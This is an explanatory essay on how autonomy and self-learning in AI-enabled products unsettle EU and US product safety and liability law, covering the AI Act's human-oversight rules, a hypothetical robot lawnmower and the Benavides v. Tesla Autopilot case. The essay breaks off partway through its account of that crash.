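# Human control and autonomy in AI-enabled products: safety and liability

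## How autonomy and self-learning unsettle product safety and liability

An AI-enabled product is a physical device or a piece of software whose behaviour depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Examples include cars that steer themselves, scanners that mark suspected tumours, and programs that book travel for their users. Most of the law that governs these products predates them. Legislators wrote it with machines such as lifts and lathes in mind, which people control and which, apart from wear, do not change after they leave the factory.

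Some AI-enabled products violate one of those expectations, and a few violate both. A product may be autonomous, meaning that it acts without a person directing or approving each step. It may also be self-learning, meaning that it keeps changing its behaviour after sale by learning from new data. When such a product injures someone, a court has to decide who could have controlled it, whether that control worked when it was needed, and who should pay.

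### Safety before sale, compensation after harm

Product law has two halves, safety and liability. Safety law applies mainly before a sale. In the European Union (EU), it puts the main duty on the manufacturer, the person who makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under their own name. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, an analysis of what harm the product could do, how likely and how severe that harm is, and how to reduce it. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineers' institution, gives the standard definitions of a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and of risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A blade is a hazard even if no one comes near it, while the risk depends on how often it touches a hand and how badly it injures it.

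The assessment starts with how the product will be used. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that the manufacturer must consider intended use, foreseeable use and, under some laws such as the one on machinery, reasonably foreseeable misuse. Accident investigations and experience with similar products help to identify these uses. Engineers then look for ways in which things could go wrong. One method that the IET describes applies a set of guidewords to each function of a product, to work out what happens if the function does not occur at all, or occurs too early, too late, too strongly or in reverse. Where the result is dangerous, the manufacturer can change the design or add a guard, and it warns users of the risks that remain. For many products the manufacturer then checks conformity with the legal requirements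 itself, while cars, trains and aircraft need approval for their components and again for the whole vehicle. The manufacturer has fewer duties after sale, but if it learns of a danger it must tell the authorities at once and act on it.

All of this assumes that the product tested is the same as the one the buyer will use. The assumption also appears outside Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use.

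Liability law applies after harm has happened. It compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying gives people who can prevent harm a reason to do so. Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that someone acted carelessly or wrongly and that this caused damage. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The EU has applied a form of it to manufacturers since the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which a new directive of 2024 replaces. Under the 1985 rules, the victim must prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it falls short of the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was, unless one of certain defences applies. Some national laws are stricter and do not require the victim to prove a defect. Most member states apply such a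 law to the person who has registered a car.

A single road accident can give rise to several of these claims. According to the European Commission, the victim typically has a strict claim against the car's owner, a fault-based claim against the driver and, if the car had a defect, a claim against its manufacturer. In practice the victim turns to the owner's insurer, because motor insurance is compulsory. The insurer pays and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim does not have to wait for someone to establish whether the driver or the brakes failed. Someone hurt by a kitchen appliance has no equivalent way to be compensated before the cause is established.

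### Autonomy, self-learning and opacity

Discussions of AI and liability often conflate three traits that cause different problems. One of them, autonomy, is a matter of degree. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, describe a range from fully manual operation to no human involvement. The threshold for counting as an AI system is low. Even if a person types in every input, a program qualifies if it generates an output that nobody specified exactly.

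The AI Act calls self-learning "adaptiveness", and the European Commission treats it as separate from autonomy. An AI system must have some autonomy, but it need not learn in use. If it does, it may give different results for the same input at different times. Either trait can occur without much of the other. A driverless taxi may run on a locked model, which stays fixed until its maker releases a new version. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's slang has hardly any autonomy, because the owner still chooses every word.

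Opacity is the difficulty of tracing how a system got from its input to its output. It often accompanies learning, because a model that has derived its own rules from data has no written rules for an engineer to read. But the learning may have ended years before the sale, and a locked model with a billion parameters is as hard to interpret as one that still changes. A thermostat that keeps a running average of its owner's preferred temperatures is self-learning but transparent.

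*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the international engineering association SAE, sets out a six-level scale of autonomy for cars.

| Level | Name | What falls to the person while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency interventions |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driving, while the system handles either steering or speed |
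| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watching the road throughout, while the system handles both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Staying ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, as long as the car stays within set conditions, such as one district of a city |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

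The biggest break lies between Levels 2 and 3. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint edition with the standards body ISO that iTeh reproduces in part, uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels. A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one vehicle can move between levels during a trip. The levels describe the roles that designers expect of person and machine, whatever the two actually do. In SAE's own example, a driver using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, stops watching the road. That person still has the role of driver while neglecting it, and the level stays the same. The scale measures only autonomy, so it does not show whether a Level 4 car learns in use or whether its engineers can explain a given swerve.

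### Most AI products on sale are locked

The phrase "machine learning" can mislead, because the learning is mostly training, which mostly ends before the product reaches anyone. The European Commission acknowledged in a footnote to its 2020 report that AI systems did not have to keep learning once in use, and that in health care they normally stopped.

Little has changed six years later, even in reinforcement learning, where systems improve by trial, error and reward and might be expected to keep learning in use. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) found that most such systems follow a pattern they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train the system, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has slipped. They want to change that practice, which could lead them to exaggerate how common it is, but accounts from other fields agree with theirs. *Comprehensive AI governance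 requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current large language models as largely static, because a model that keeps updating its parameters tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones. A medical review from the same year, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, describes most medical AI in use as effectively locked. None of these works counts products, so "most" rests on specialists' judgement.

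There are exceptions. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developer collects data on which suggestions users accept, trains on that data and releases a new model, in a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that matches drivers with passengers and updates its estimates as results come in. Both are software services whose errors usually lead to no more than an extra keystroke or a few minutes' wait. Cursor Tab also shows that the distinction between locked and self-learning products can be unclear. Each release is a fixed model, but with several releases a day, a safety assessor would have little time to examine any of them.

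The law helps explain why self-learning products are scarce. According to *Who moved my scan?*, an article on the regulation of AI in health care, many developers switch off a system's ability to learn at deployment to avoid seeking FDA approval again. Safety engineering also discourages learning during operation. The IET calls it inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because every change requires an impact assessment and fresh verification before the system returns to service. Manufacturers have kept self-learning products off the market partly because the law cannot handle them, so the scarcity of these products is weak evidence that the law is adequate.

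Even a locked model can perform worse over time, because seasons change, sensors age, and the data it receives drift away from its training data. A camera system that worked in June can do worse in December although its parameters are the same. The manufacturer can at least foresee this kind of decline and test for it, since the model itself does not change.

### The Commission's 2020 report

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its report on safety and liability (COM(2020) 64) in February 2020, together with a White Paper on AI, as a basis for consultation. The report created no law, and its proposals are worded as possibilities. Its value is in showing clearly where existing rules might fail.

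According to the Commission, where a manufacturer can determine a product's future behaviour in advance, existing safety law already requires it to assess the product's use over its whole lifetime, and autonomy alone adds no new legal problem. Where the manufacturer cannot determine that behaviour, the assessment made before sale "may no longer reflect the use, functioning or behaviour of the product". The Commission raised the possibility of a second risk assessment for products that change in important ways during their lives, for example by taking on a function that the manufacturer had not foreseen.

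The Commission could draw on two precedents for reassessing a product after it changes. Under railway law, anyone who modifies a certified rail vehicle must follow a set procedure, with criteria for deciding whether the authority has to be involved. Under EU guidance at the time, a software update that substantially modified a product could turn it into a new product, which then needed a fresh check against safety law. But both precedents concern a change that someone makes on a known day, whereas a self-learning product changes in small steps, each of which may look unimportant. The Commission wanted "the appropriate economic operator" to carry out the new assessment, but it did not specify who that was or how to tell when an assessment was due.

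The report then turns to human control, the ability of people to decide what they delegate to a product, to steer it and to stop it. A self-learning machine might depart from what its manufacturer intended and what its users expect. The Commission therefore asked "how and whether" people delegate decisions to AI products in pursuit of goals that people have chosen. "Whether" refers to the decision to hand over a task at all, which a buyer or an employer usually makes once, while "how" covers the limits on the machine, its supervision and the means of stopping it. Self-learning complicates both because the product's behaviour may change after a person has agreed to delegate. The Commission noted that product safety law did not explicitly address human oversight of self-learning products and suggested requirements from the design stage onwards, an idea later adopted in the AI Act.

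On liability, the Commission worried mostly about proof. A product may combine parts, software and data from many suppliers, and a victim may not know whom to sue. Understanding the algorithm takes expertise that can cost more than the claim is worth, and the victim may need the cooperation of the company they want to sue to get access to the algorithm and its data. In fault-based claims, when no person directed the harmful act, it is also unclear whose conduct the court should examine, or what would count as carelessness in someone who merely relied on the machine.

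Under strict liability for defects, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless, but the 1985 directive contained two defences well suited to self-learning products. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation (the later-defect defence), or if the state of knowledge at that time could not have revealed it (the development-risk defence). The Commission expected both defences to become more common. It proposed to revisit the notion of "putting into circulation" and asked for views on shifting the burden of proof in favour of victims. For products that expose the public to serious danger, it raised the possibility of combining strict liability with compulsory insurance, as an expert group had suggested in 2019.

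The Commission thought that existing laws could in principle cope, but that these difficulties together might leave some victims without compensation they ought to receive.

### A robot lawnmower in two versions

The Commission mentions "automatic lawnmowers" once, as products that people may expect to be safe, just as they may expect surgical robots to be. A mower is a simple example for showing which parts of the law become hard to apply. It could have a camera and an image model that labels whatever is ahead as grass or obstacle. The mower works by itself while the owner is out, and its blade stops for obstacles.

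The manufacturer sells the product in two versions. In the locked version, the image model changes only when the manufacturer sends a new release. The self-learning version adapts to the garden where it is used. Whenever the owner taps "carry on" after a needless stop, the software lowers the weight of the visual features that triggered the stop.

The risk assessment begins the same way for the locked and self-learning versions of the mower. The intended use is mowing a private lawn, and a foreseeable misuse is leaving the machine on while children play. The hazard is the blade, which can cause severe injury. To estimate the probability of injury, engineers place dummy feet in front of the mower thousands of times, with and without shoes, in long grass and in shade, and count how often it fails to stop. For the locked version, the measured failure rate applies to every machine running the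 same release, to the extent that real gardens resemble the test lawn. For the self-learning version, it applies only when the mower is new, because learning can change how the machine behaves.

Suppose pale, round mushrooms grow in one garden in June, and the owner dismisses the mower's stops for them thirty or forty times. By August the mower is less likely to stop for small, pale, round objects, including bare toes. The list of uses, the hazard and its severity are still right, but the estimate of probability and the test behind it are out of date. The mower next door has learned something else, so the manufacturer cannot correct the estimate by retesting one machine.

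Engineers have partial remedies. The IET recommends regular monitoring and automated tests of a changed model against the original pass criteria. The mower could run its model on a stored set of foot images after every lesson and discard any lesson that made it fail. The IET also expects many systems to need a layer of fixed rules around the AI component to keep it within safe limits. In a mower, that layer could be a guard and a contact sensor that cuts the power regardless of the image model's output. The manufacturer can then assess the fixed layer and treat the learning component as unreliable. This seems the most promising remedy, though it protects only against dangers that a simple rule can catch in time, and a contact sensor may act too late to stop a spinning blade from causing injury.

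Suppose that in August the mower cuts the foot of a neighbour's child. The parents look first to the owner, who is the operator, the person who runs the product and benefits from it. If the owner ignored a warning in the manual about children, the parents have a good fault-based claim against the owner, whichever version of the mower was involved. If the owner followed the manual and the child came through a gap in the hedge, the parents may find no careless act to base a claim on. This difficulty is the same for both versions because it comes from the mower's autonomy, which means nobody was mowing.

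So the parents turn to the manufacturer and try to prove that the mower was defective. With the locked version, their expert can obtain the same release, recreate the scene and test whether the mower again fails to detect a foot. This costs money, and the expert may never learn why the mower fails because the model is opaque. But the parents have to show that the mower was not safe enough, and repeated failures can show that without an explanation.

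With the self-learning version, the expert needs the model as it stood on that afternoon. If the mower stored no copy, or kept learning for a week before anyone switched it off, the best evidence is gone. Even with a copy, the manufacturer can raise the later-defect defence, since the mower did recognise feet on the day of sale. The parents have a strong argument that a mower had a design defect from the start if an owner's taps could teach it to ignore toes. The dispute then shifts to what the manufacturer could have known about the effects of its learning rule, and the manufacturer can raise the development-risk defence. The European Commission asked under what conditions self-learning should prolong a manufacturer's liability, and how far the manufacturer should have foreseen the changes, but it left both questions open.

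### The objection that "autonomous" misleads

The mower's story involves several people, including the engineers who wrote the learning rule, whoever decided that the rule needed no lower limit, and the impatient owner. Kim (2023), a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" obscure the role of such people. Kim prefers to speak of "AI-mediated" harm. On this view, humans still control AI, but that control is spread across many people.

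When a machine carries out a task without anyone intervening, Kim would call that automation, because people conceived, planned and configured the process beforehand. Autonomy in the full sense implies will and choice, which these systems lack. Kim also argues that current machine-learning systems produce the same output when given the same input under the same conditions. If a car leaves the road, the cause lies in the model its developers chose, the data they trained it on, the details of the learning algorithm and the scene in front of the car. Seemingly erratic behaviour comes mainly from surroundings that nobody fully anticipated.

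Kim mainly criticizes the Commission's own papers. In a 2022 assessment of new liability rules, Commission officials wrote that continuous adaptation might make it impossible to prove a link between a harmful output and any person's fault. Kim fears that such language may lead legislators to underestimate what people can do to prevent harm, and judges to excuse a responsible person because the machine seems to come between that person and the harm. Courts have long dealt with complex causation in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Some legal systems hold a defendant liable if it is more likely than not that the defendant caused the loss. Others make each possible contributor pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the loss. Kim wants these approaches exhausted before lawmakers create new ones.

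The objection has support from engineers on vocabulary. The driving standard lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among deprecated terms, according to iTeh's copy of the joint edition. The European Commission conceded in 2020 that autonomous behaviour did not, at that stage, mean that products performed tasks their developers had not foreseen. "Autonomy" is still a useful word for acting without step-by-step direction, as long as it is not taken to mean that no human is answerable.

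The argument from determinism helps a victim less. Reproducing an output requires the model, the input and the conditions, which only the manufacturer has, or nobody if the product has overwritten them. And if ten companies each have a little control over a product, the parents of an injured child may be in about the same position as if nobody controlled it. Kim grants much of this, accepting that such cases will be hard to prove and that the remedy has to include proper records of the model's training and the device's operation, with access for those who need them. That is close to what the Commission wanted, which suggests that the two sides disagree more about the problem than about the remedy.

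They also agree that precautions should follow the degree of risk. Kim contrasts automated driving on a highway with automated lawn trimming in a private garden, where far fewer events would surprise the designer. That seems right for a mower whose software stays fixed, but the manufacturer of a self-learning mower would also have to limit what the mower can learn from the garden and its owner.

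## Human oversight as a design requirement in European AI policy

A manufacturer can limit in advance what an autonomous product can do. It can also build the product so that people can watch it, correct it and switch it off. This is the aim of human-centred AI, a design approach that treats AI systems as tools for goals that people set. Human control is central to this approach because people need to be able to steer or stop a tool when it departs from their goals.

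The EU adopted human oversight of AI as voluntary guidance in 2019 and as law in 2024. No manufacturer has to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### The 2019 guidelines

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of independent experts that advised the European Commission, published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an official summary, lists human agency and oversight first. Agency here means people's ability to make their own informed decisions. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, part of a guide for researchers, reproduces the passage in which the group derived this requirement from "respect for human autonomy". Autonomy in that phrase refers to people running their own lives, not to the autonomy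 of products.

The group named three arrangements for oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, as when a nurse confirms each dose before an infusion pump delivers it. The group warned that this is often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the system's design and then monitor it in operation, as when the pump doses by itself while a nurse watches a screen with alarms. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. For example, a hospital committee might allow the pump on surgical wards and ban it from the children's ward. One pump can have all three arrangements at once, with different people in each role.

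The guidelines were not binding. The digital rights group Access Now, which had a member on the panel, supported them in *Laying down the law on AI* but stressed that a voluntary framework could only be a first step. The AI Act of 2024 is binding, and its first article makes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI one of the Act's purposes (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

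### Choice, correction and answerability

People give at least three reasons for human control, and each calls for a different design.

One reason for human control is that people should decide what they delegate, even if the machine does the job better. A patient may reasonably accept slightly worse pain relief to control the pump themselves. This reason is weaker when other people bear the risk. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, counts a car that will not start for a drunk driver as a sensible limit on human control. The person who chooses is also often not the person affected, as when a hospital chooses a patient's pump.

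Another reason for human oversight is the hope that a person will catch the machine's errors. The supervisor can do this only with enough time, the right information and some way of telling a bad output from a good one. A supervisor can also introduce errors. For example, a nurse might review 1,000 doses proposed by a pump, 20 of which are wrong. If the nurse stops half of the wrong doses but makes 1% of the 980 correct doses wrong, the review prevents ten errors and adds about ten. It then only causes delay, unless the errors it prevented were more serious than those it added. Shneiderman, who favours human control, concedes that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do.

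The remaining reason is answerability, meaning that someone must be able to explain a harm and take responsibility for it. Where liability is strict, compensation alone does not require this, so the argument has to rest on blame and on the care people take when they know they may be blamed. But naming someone on a form is not enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some legal responsibility, typically criminal, depends on knowledge, intention and opportunity. Blaming a person who had none of these is unfair, and courts may refuse to do it.

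A product can meet the demands of one of these reasons but not another. A patient may choose an implanted defibrillator after a long talk with a cardiologist, and the manufacturer is responsible for its defects, but nobody can correct the device in the second before it delivers a mistaken shock. A doctor who signs off hundreds of machine-read scans in an afternoon is responsible for all of them but may correct almost none. Two trained officers who check each match from a face recognition camera can correct it and are responsible for it, but the people who walked past the camera had no choice about being scanned.

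### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the assumption that people lose control as machines gain autonomy. He traces it to a ten-level list that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer ignores the person. Each step up the list reduces the person's control. Shneiderman finds the same trade-off in SAE's levels for cars and calls them misleading.

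He replaces the single line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that a good design can score high on both. His plainest example is a phone camera, where automation helps users get the picture they want. The camera sets the aperture, corrects for shaking hands and picks a focus point on its own. The user sees the result before taking the picture and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to the friend behind it.

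Shneiderman wants some products outside that corner of the diagram. Airbags and pacemakers need high automation and low human control because they have to act before a person could. Piano playing calls for high control and little automation because the effort is part of its purpose. He also warns of dangers at both extremes. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight software acted on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. At the other extreme, a pilot with unlimited control could engage reverse thrust in mid-air, so aircraft have an interlock that prevents this until a gauge in the landing gear detects the ground.

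Shneiderman's most useful case for product safety compares four designs for a pump that gives pain medicine after surgery. The first is a plain drip that gives a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation or human control. The second is more automated and varies the dose by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors, but the patient cannot control it, and the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. The third gives the patient a trigger. To prevent overdoses, the pump gives no further dose for six to ten minutes after each one and caps the total over one to four hours. The fourth, which Shneiderman prefers, keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to fit the dose to the patient and the disease. It also gives the patient an explanation of its limits, while staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps and review their records.

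The preferred pump does look better than the other three, but it exposes a weakness in the theory, which treats human control as a single axis even though at least three parties hold some of it: the patient with the trigger, the nurse at the bedside and the staff in the control centre. Letting the control centre lower a dose increases its staff's control and reduces another party's. Shneiderman acknowledges that there are no objective measures of control and autonomy yet, so nobody can check a manufacturer's claim that its product is high on both. He argues from examples and does not test the four pumps against one another.

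Later writers have also made the framework stricter. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats any combination of high autonomy and low human control as a problem, giving the example of trading algorithms that could unsettle a market before any trader reacts. Yet pacemakers operate with just as little human control, and few people object to them. Shneiderman's original account explains the difference better. He reserves low human control for tasks that engineers understand well and can predict, and he expects extensive testing. A self-learning product would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

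### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, start from autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners had agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but not on what that meant. Having a human in the loop was not enough, because a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is also in the loop. The philosophers propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing and intend for civilian machines as well.

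Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system passes the test if it would have behaved differently, in the right way, had the reasons or the facts been different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly failed this test because it was recognizing snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

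The reasons can come from people other than the machine's user. A driverless car should follow the traffic rules a society has adopted, even if its passenger is in a hurry. Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the software. A car that handles cyclists badly may still be under meaningful human control on a road closed to cyclists.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in a system's design or use to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present when the harm occurs, just as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink. The condition fails if no single person has both kinds of understanding. This would happen, for example, if a weapon's programmers knew its limits but assumed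 that commanders would answer for it, while the commanders accepted responsibility but overestimated the weapon.

Shneiderman's preferred pain pump can fail both conditions. Suppose a visitor sees a sleeping patient wince and squeezes the trigger. The reason for giving morphine on request is that the patient is awake enough to feel pain and ask for relief. A pump that responds to any squeeze does not track that reason, even though a person is controlling it. A sensor that blocks the dose when breathing slows would improve the tracking by taking control away from whoever holds the trigger.

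Machine learning adds a subtler failure. In the hospital's records, patients who squeezed often might also have tolerated large doses, because many of them had taken opioids for years. A model trained on those records may raise the dose for anyone who squeezes often, including a frightened patient who has never had morphine.

As for tracing, the manufacturer's data scientist may know that the records included few patients with failing kidneys, for whom morphine is more dangerous, but assume that hospitals will keep such patients off the pump. The nurse accepts responsibility for the patient but believes that the pump adjusts for kidney disease. Both are competent, and the nurse is standing by the bed, yet the pump is not under meaningful human control. A warning on the screen and an hour of training might give the nurse the missing information.

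The theory is more useful for finding such gaps than for showing that none remain. Its proponents accept that someone has to set a threshold for how reliably a system must track reasons, and that people will disagree about whose reasons count. They also accept that a system can meet both conditions and still do wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control. Tracking is also hard to verify in an opaque model, because the tester has to guess which changes of circumstance might reveal another irrelevant feature that the model relies on.

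### What the manufacturer must build

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a use for such components. The Act calls a system's manufacturer its "provider" and anyone who uses the system under their own authority a "deployer", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The hospital is the deployer of the pain pump. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes from that month's postponement.

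Paragraph 1 requires the manufacturer to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore meant to supplement safe design, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a poorly designed dosing model by relying on a nurse to catch its errors.

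Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The manufacturer can build a measure into the product where technically feasible, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A lockout on the pump, for example, is built in, while ward staff carry out an hourly check of the patient's breathing. The difference matters at night, because the lockout works equally well at any hour but the hourly check depends on how many nurses are on duty.

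Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the pain pump |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies | Instructions that name the patient groups missing from the training data, and a screen with the dose history |
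| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong | Training, and a prompt to look at the patient as well as the display |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A display that distinguishes a lockout from a blocked tube |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A switch to a dose that the nurse sets by hand |
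| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that leaves the patient safe |

Point (e) is harder to meet than it looks because the safe state depends on the drug. Stopping a morphine pump usually leaves a patient in pain but breathing. Stopping a pump that delivers a drug to keep up blood pressure can kill the patient, so its safe state may be to keep running at the last rate a nurse confirmed. Point (b) is the weakest of the five because it only requires the manufacturer to help people remain aware of a bias, and people who are aware of a bias may still act on it.

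Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies only to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that specifies a number of people. It is also the closest the article comes to requiring a human in the loop, a phrase it never uses.

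Of the three reasons for control, Article 14 mostly addresses correction. Point (d) protects the overseer's choice, not the patient's. Point (a) covers half of tracing because it requires that someone be able to understand the machine, but nothing in the article ensures that the same person expects to be held responsible for it.

### Who must supervise

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must use the pump according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Authority matters most for answerability, and a nurse who has to telephone a consultant before switching the pump to manual does not have it. But the article sets no limit on how many pumps one nurse may watch, and it leaves the hospital free to organize its own staff.

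The hospital must also monitor the pump in operation. If it has reason to think the pump presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the manufacturer first. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

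The hospital must keep the pump's automatic logs that are under its control for a period that suits the pump's purpose, and for at least six months. Logs would help an injured patient show what the pump did. They would be less useful with a self-learning pump, unless they also recorded the state of the model at the time. A patient who consults a lawyer after a year may also find that the hospital has deleted them.

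Article 26 does little to protect the patient's own choice. Employers must tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system, and people must be told when a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses helps to make decisions about them. A pump that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list, so whether the patient learns that software is choosing the dose will depend on other law, such as the rules on consent to treatment.

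A person who supervises a product at home may have no duties under the Act. The owner of a robot lawnmower, for example, is not a deployer, because mowing one's own lawn is a personal activity. Even if the manufacturer of a household product has to build in a stop button, Article 26 does not require anyone to stay close enough to use it.

### Dates, standards and the products covered

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set later dates for both Article 14 and Article 26.

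| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. A manufacturer that follows a harmonized standard, one that the EU has formally recognized, is legally presumed to comply. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reported in May that the requirements had been about to take effect before the relevant standards were final, which industry widely regarded as unworkable. The lack of standards is a particular problem for Article 14, because the Act sets no numerical threshold for "effectively overseen". It does not specify how many seconds a nurse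 should have to react, or what share of the pump's errors a nurse should catch.

The European Union instructed the Commission to have support measures ready in time, but the new dates are fixed and apply even if the standards are not ready. Until the standards are available, manufacturers have to rely on guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, and on Commission guidelines about which systems are high-risk. The Commission guidelines were still in draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

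Annex I has two parts, and only products in Section A fall directly under Article 14. They include medical devices, toys, lifts, radio equipment and protective equipment. Section B covers cars, trains, ships and aircraft, and since July 2026 also machinery. AI in these products can count as high-risk, but the oversight requirement applies to them only once lawmakers write an equivalent into each sector's law. Caroli describes how the European Parliament, with strong support from industry and the German chancellor, tried to place all twelve Section A sectors outside the Act's direct scope, though only machinery was moved.

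A Section A product is covered only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product is of a kind that requires an assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a feature intended only for convenience or efficiency does not have a safety function. A component still counts if its failure endangers health, which would include the pump's dosing model. The Commission may also limit individual requirements for these products, including Article 14, where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, a year before the duties begin.

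A further exemption covers older designs. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a pump before the rules start to apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union explained this exemption in terms of units, types and models, which suits a locked product. It did not address a pump whose documented design stays the same while its dosing algorithm keeps learning on the ward.

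## The Key Largo crash and the trial of Tesla's Autopilot

The AI Act's oversight requirement has not taken effect, and it will not apply directly to cars. Meanwhile, courts in the United States have had to decide who pays when a person responsible for supervising an automated product stops doing so. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla was held liable for about $243 million and has appealed.

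The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for two features that work together. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The combination is Level 2 on SAE's scale, so the driver must watch the road throughout and does not get the legal immunity that the United Kingdom has legislated for users of self-driving cars.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

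The fullest public account of the crash is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling of 26 June 2025 on which claims and expert witnesses could go before a jury. The two sides agreed on most of what happened. Judge Beth Bloom did not decide who was right, and where the evidence conflicted, she had to read it in favour of the plaintiffs, the man who survived and the family of the woman who died.

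George McGee bought his Model S early in 2019, partly to make his regular 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys easier. On the night of 25 April, he was driving with Autopilot on a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a rural, mostly unlit two-lane road where people walk and park along the roadside. Because this was not a highway, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake.

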